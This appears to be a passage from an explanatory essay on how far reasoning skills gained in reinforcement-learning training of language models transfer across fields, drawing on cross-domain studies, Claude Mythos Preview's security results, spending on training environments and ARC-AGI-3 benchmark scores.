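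The improvement in other reasoning is less impressive than it looks because about two-thirds of it came from a single planning test, on which the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The researchers also started with a base model, which may have failed many questions only because it didn't answer them in the expected form. The programming result is more convincing. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the programming score from 29.7 to 40.6, while copying solutions lowered it to 21.9.

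### Some skills need their own training

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared six fields: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and answering questions about tables. They trained Qwen models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights on 3,000 problems from one field at a time, then tested each model on all six.

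Models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when the training problems came from other fields. They improved at logic, predicting what programs do, and reasoning about tables mainly when trained on the same kind of problem. Training in other fields also helped less on harder tests, even in mathematics and programming. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the internet text used in pre-training contains plenty of mathematics, code and science, so almost any practice at reasoning helps a model use what it already knows.

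A model trained mainly in one field can do far worse in another than a model trained on several. Cheng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-weight model on all six fields, and another team trained the same base model mainly on mathematics. The mathematics model scored 47.5% on a competition mathematics test, compared with 34.9% for the mixed model. On "zebra puzzles", which ask the solver to work out from clues who lives in which house, the mathematics model scored 0.5% and the mixed model 45.2%. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a similar gap on a different logic test, where training on logic brought accuracy to about 97%, while models trained on other fields mostly levelled off at around 30%.

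Transfer to mathematics may also come from making existing skill more reliable. When Cheng and colleagues allowed 64 attempts at each competition problem, the 7-billion-weight base model did as well as the trained one, so it could already reach many of the answers occasionally. On zebra puzzles, however, the trained models solved problems that the base models could not solve even with many attempts.

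Later work supports this interpretation. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that rewarding good answers to ordinary chat prompts improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Cheng and colleagues also cite research in which random or wrong rewards improved mathematics scores, especially in Qwen models. Cheng's and Huan's teams both used Qwen models, so their results may overstate how easily mathematics improves in other models.

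### When training in one field harms another

Training on one task can cause negative transfer to another because the model uses the same weights for both. A small training step on task A changes the error on task B by about

−η (g_A · g_B)

Here η is the size of the step, and g_A and g_B list how each task's error changes as each weight increases. The product g_A · g_B is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If g_A is (2, 1) and g_B is (1, −3), the sum is 2 − 3 = −1, so B's error rises by η. The change to the first weight lowers B's error by 2η, but the change to the second raises it by 3η.

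Cheng and colleagues saw negative transfer when they trained a model on harder mathematics problems. The model scored 5.9 points higher on a difficult mathematics contest than it did when trained on a mixture of easy and hard problems, but 9.2 points lower on a basic programming test. A developer that trains its model to top a mathematics leaderboard could therefore make it worse at ordinary programming.

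The order of training matters too. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, a 2026 paper, models trained on mathematics and then on chat scored 9.6 points lower on chat than models trained on chat alone. The reverse order lowered mathematics scores by only 1.3 points. The paper calls this "rigidity", because earlier training limits what the model learns later.

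Training on several fields together seems to avoid much of the harm. Cheng and colleagues' mixed model matched or beat single-field models on most tests, though it was trained on six times as many problems in total. The survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) reports that training on code alone lowered mathematics scores by 3.31%, while a mixture of mathematics, code and puzzles gave the most robust results overall. It also notes that using different prompt formats in training and testing can severely reduce transfer, so formatting may cause some of the apparent harm.

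*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared a model trained on several fields with one trained only on mathematics, giving each 64 attempts at 30 competition problems. The mixed model did better on 16 problems and worse on 11. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 44% of the time. This is therefore weak evidence that training on other fields helps with mathematics, but it suggests that such training does little harm.

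Developers may be able to increase transfer by choosing their training problems well. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) measured how much training on 1,000 problems from one field improved performance in each of the others. The pattern differed markedly from field to field, so the paper proposes favouring problems from the fields that help the others most. All these experiments used far smaller models and much less training than frontier systems do, and larger models may transfer skills better.

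### Claude Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known case of carry-over in a frontier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a "striking leap" in the model's scores on many benchmarks. The company gave the model only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic said these security skills came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and not from explicit training.

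A modest general improvement can look like a sudden new skill when a task has many steps. In one of Anthropic's tests, an earlier model turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks about 1% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 72% of the time. If an attack required 20 successful steps, raising the success rate per step from 79% to about 98% would produce this change.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into an index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute also found a step up, in a field where AI was already improving rapidly.

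The practical gain in finding flaws is less clear. In May 2026, 21 major organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, which is heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in this work are fewer false alarms overall and better judgement about which flaws matter.

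Mythos Preview improved in areas well beyond security. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* finds a similar jump on the general Epoch Capabilities Index. *Claude Mythos #3* attributes the jump largely to the model's greater size and finds no break in the trend after accounting for size. This fits the deep hypothesis, which predicts that a larger model will get better at many things together, including some its developer did not target.

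But hacking is closely related to programming, the field in which Claude models have long been strongest. Pre-training text also contains much about software security, so Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that skill would carry over here. Mythos is good evidence that skill spreads between neighbouring fields. It would be much stronger evidence for a deep world if training on code had improved the model equally at, say, negotiating. Outsiders also have to rely on Anthropic's account of what it trained the model to do.

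### What developers pay for

AI companies' spending suggests that they don't expect skill learned in one field to carry over automatically to every other. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on reinforcement learning environments. These are simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. For example, a model might have to summarise revenue by region in an imitation spreadsheet program.

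Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at AI companies and the start-ups that supply them. One founder said mathematics tasks were easy to make but transferred less well to other abilities. Demand was growing quickly for tasks based on office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. A task usually costs $200 to $2,000, so $1 billion could buy 500,000 to 5 million of them. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a good imitation of a complex product such as Slack, a workplace messaging service, can cost about $300,000.

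Companies pay for imitation office software to teach models office work, which shows that skill learned from mathematics doesn't fully carry over. Transfer may still be strong, since even a very able graduate has to learn an employer's systems. One researcher told Barber and Denain that tasks should draw on common skills, which suggests that buyers expect some carry-over. Companies also spend little on this software compared with computing. OpenAI alone expected to spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

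Epoch AI considers this spending stronger evidence for the contingent hypothesis than Claudiness, the tendency of Claude models to do well at agent tasks but worse at mathematics. It also sees no obvious limit in principle to how many skills developers could add this way. AI could therefore become very general even if the contingent hypothesis is true, but it would cost much more.

### Tests on unfamiliar tasks

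Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that were not in their training data, then checking whether scores rise with general capability. This is hard because outsiders don't know what the training data contains. Benchmarks that the best models fail also attract more attention, which could make transfer look weaker than it is.

ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games without instructions, comes close to such a test because the scored games are not public. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that the models often understood the immediate effect of an action but misunderstood the game as a whole. Scores then rose very quickly, as ARC Prize's *Results* shows. ARC-AGI-2, in the third column, is an older test that uses still visual puzzles.

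| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |

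GPT-6 Astra also learned the games efficiently. With OpenAI's preferred software, it used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, based on ARC Prize's tests of about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize considers the result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

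The scores are hard to explain if models can do only what developers have specifically taught them. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, ARC Prize credited Opus 5's gain to stronger logical reasoning. But anyone can play the public sample games, and a developer could build thousands of similar ones for training. The scores don't show how much each company did this. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had already warned that AI reasoning still depended on what a model's training covered, and that this could contaminate benchmarks in new ways.

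Inkling 2 Small, a model from the American company Thinking Machines, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 are about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2 but 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3. One underlying ability would not normally produce such different results on two tests of reasoning. The contrast may be partly a threshold effect, as in the 20-step example, because a player has to get many moves right to finish a game. Differences in testing software can also change the scores greatly.

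An open-weight model has done well on ARC-AGI-3 without training on the test games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a coding agent that used the model to score 75.56% in nine hours on a single graphics processor. The agent tested guesses about each game's rules and saved the confirmed rules and useful code in files. Programming skill therefore seems to help with unfamiliar games when the software around the model lets it use that skill. Frieder credits the result to many complementary choices in design and training, so it is evidence of good engineering as well as transfer.

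AI companies could run a cleaner test because they know what is in their training data. A company could leave one field out of a frontier model's post-training and compare the model's progress in that field with its progress in the fields that were included. It could also record how many tasks it had to buy to bring each new model up to a professional standard in a new field. If that number kept falling as the models learned more fields, more of each new skill would be coming from earlier training in other fields.
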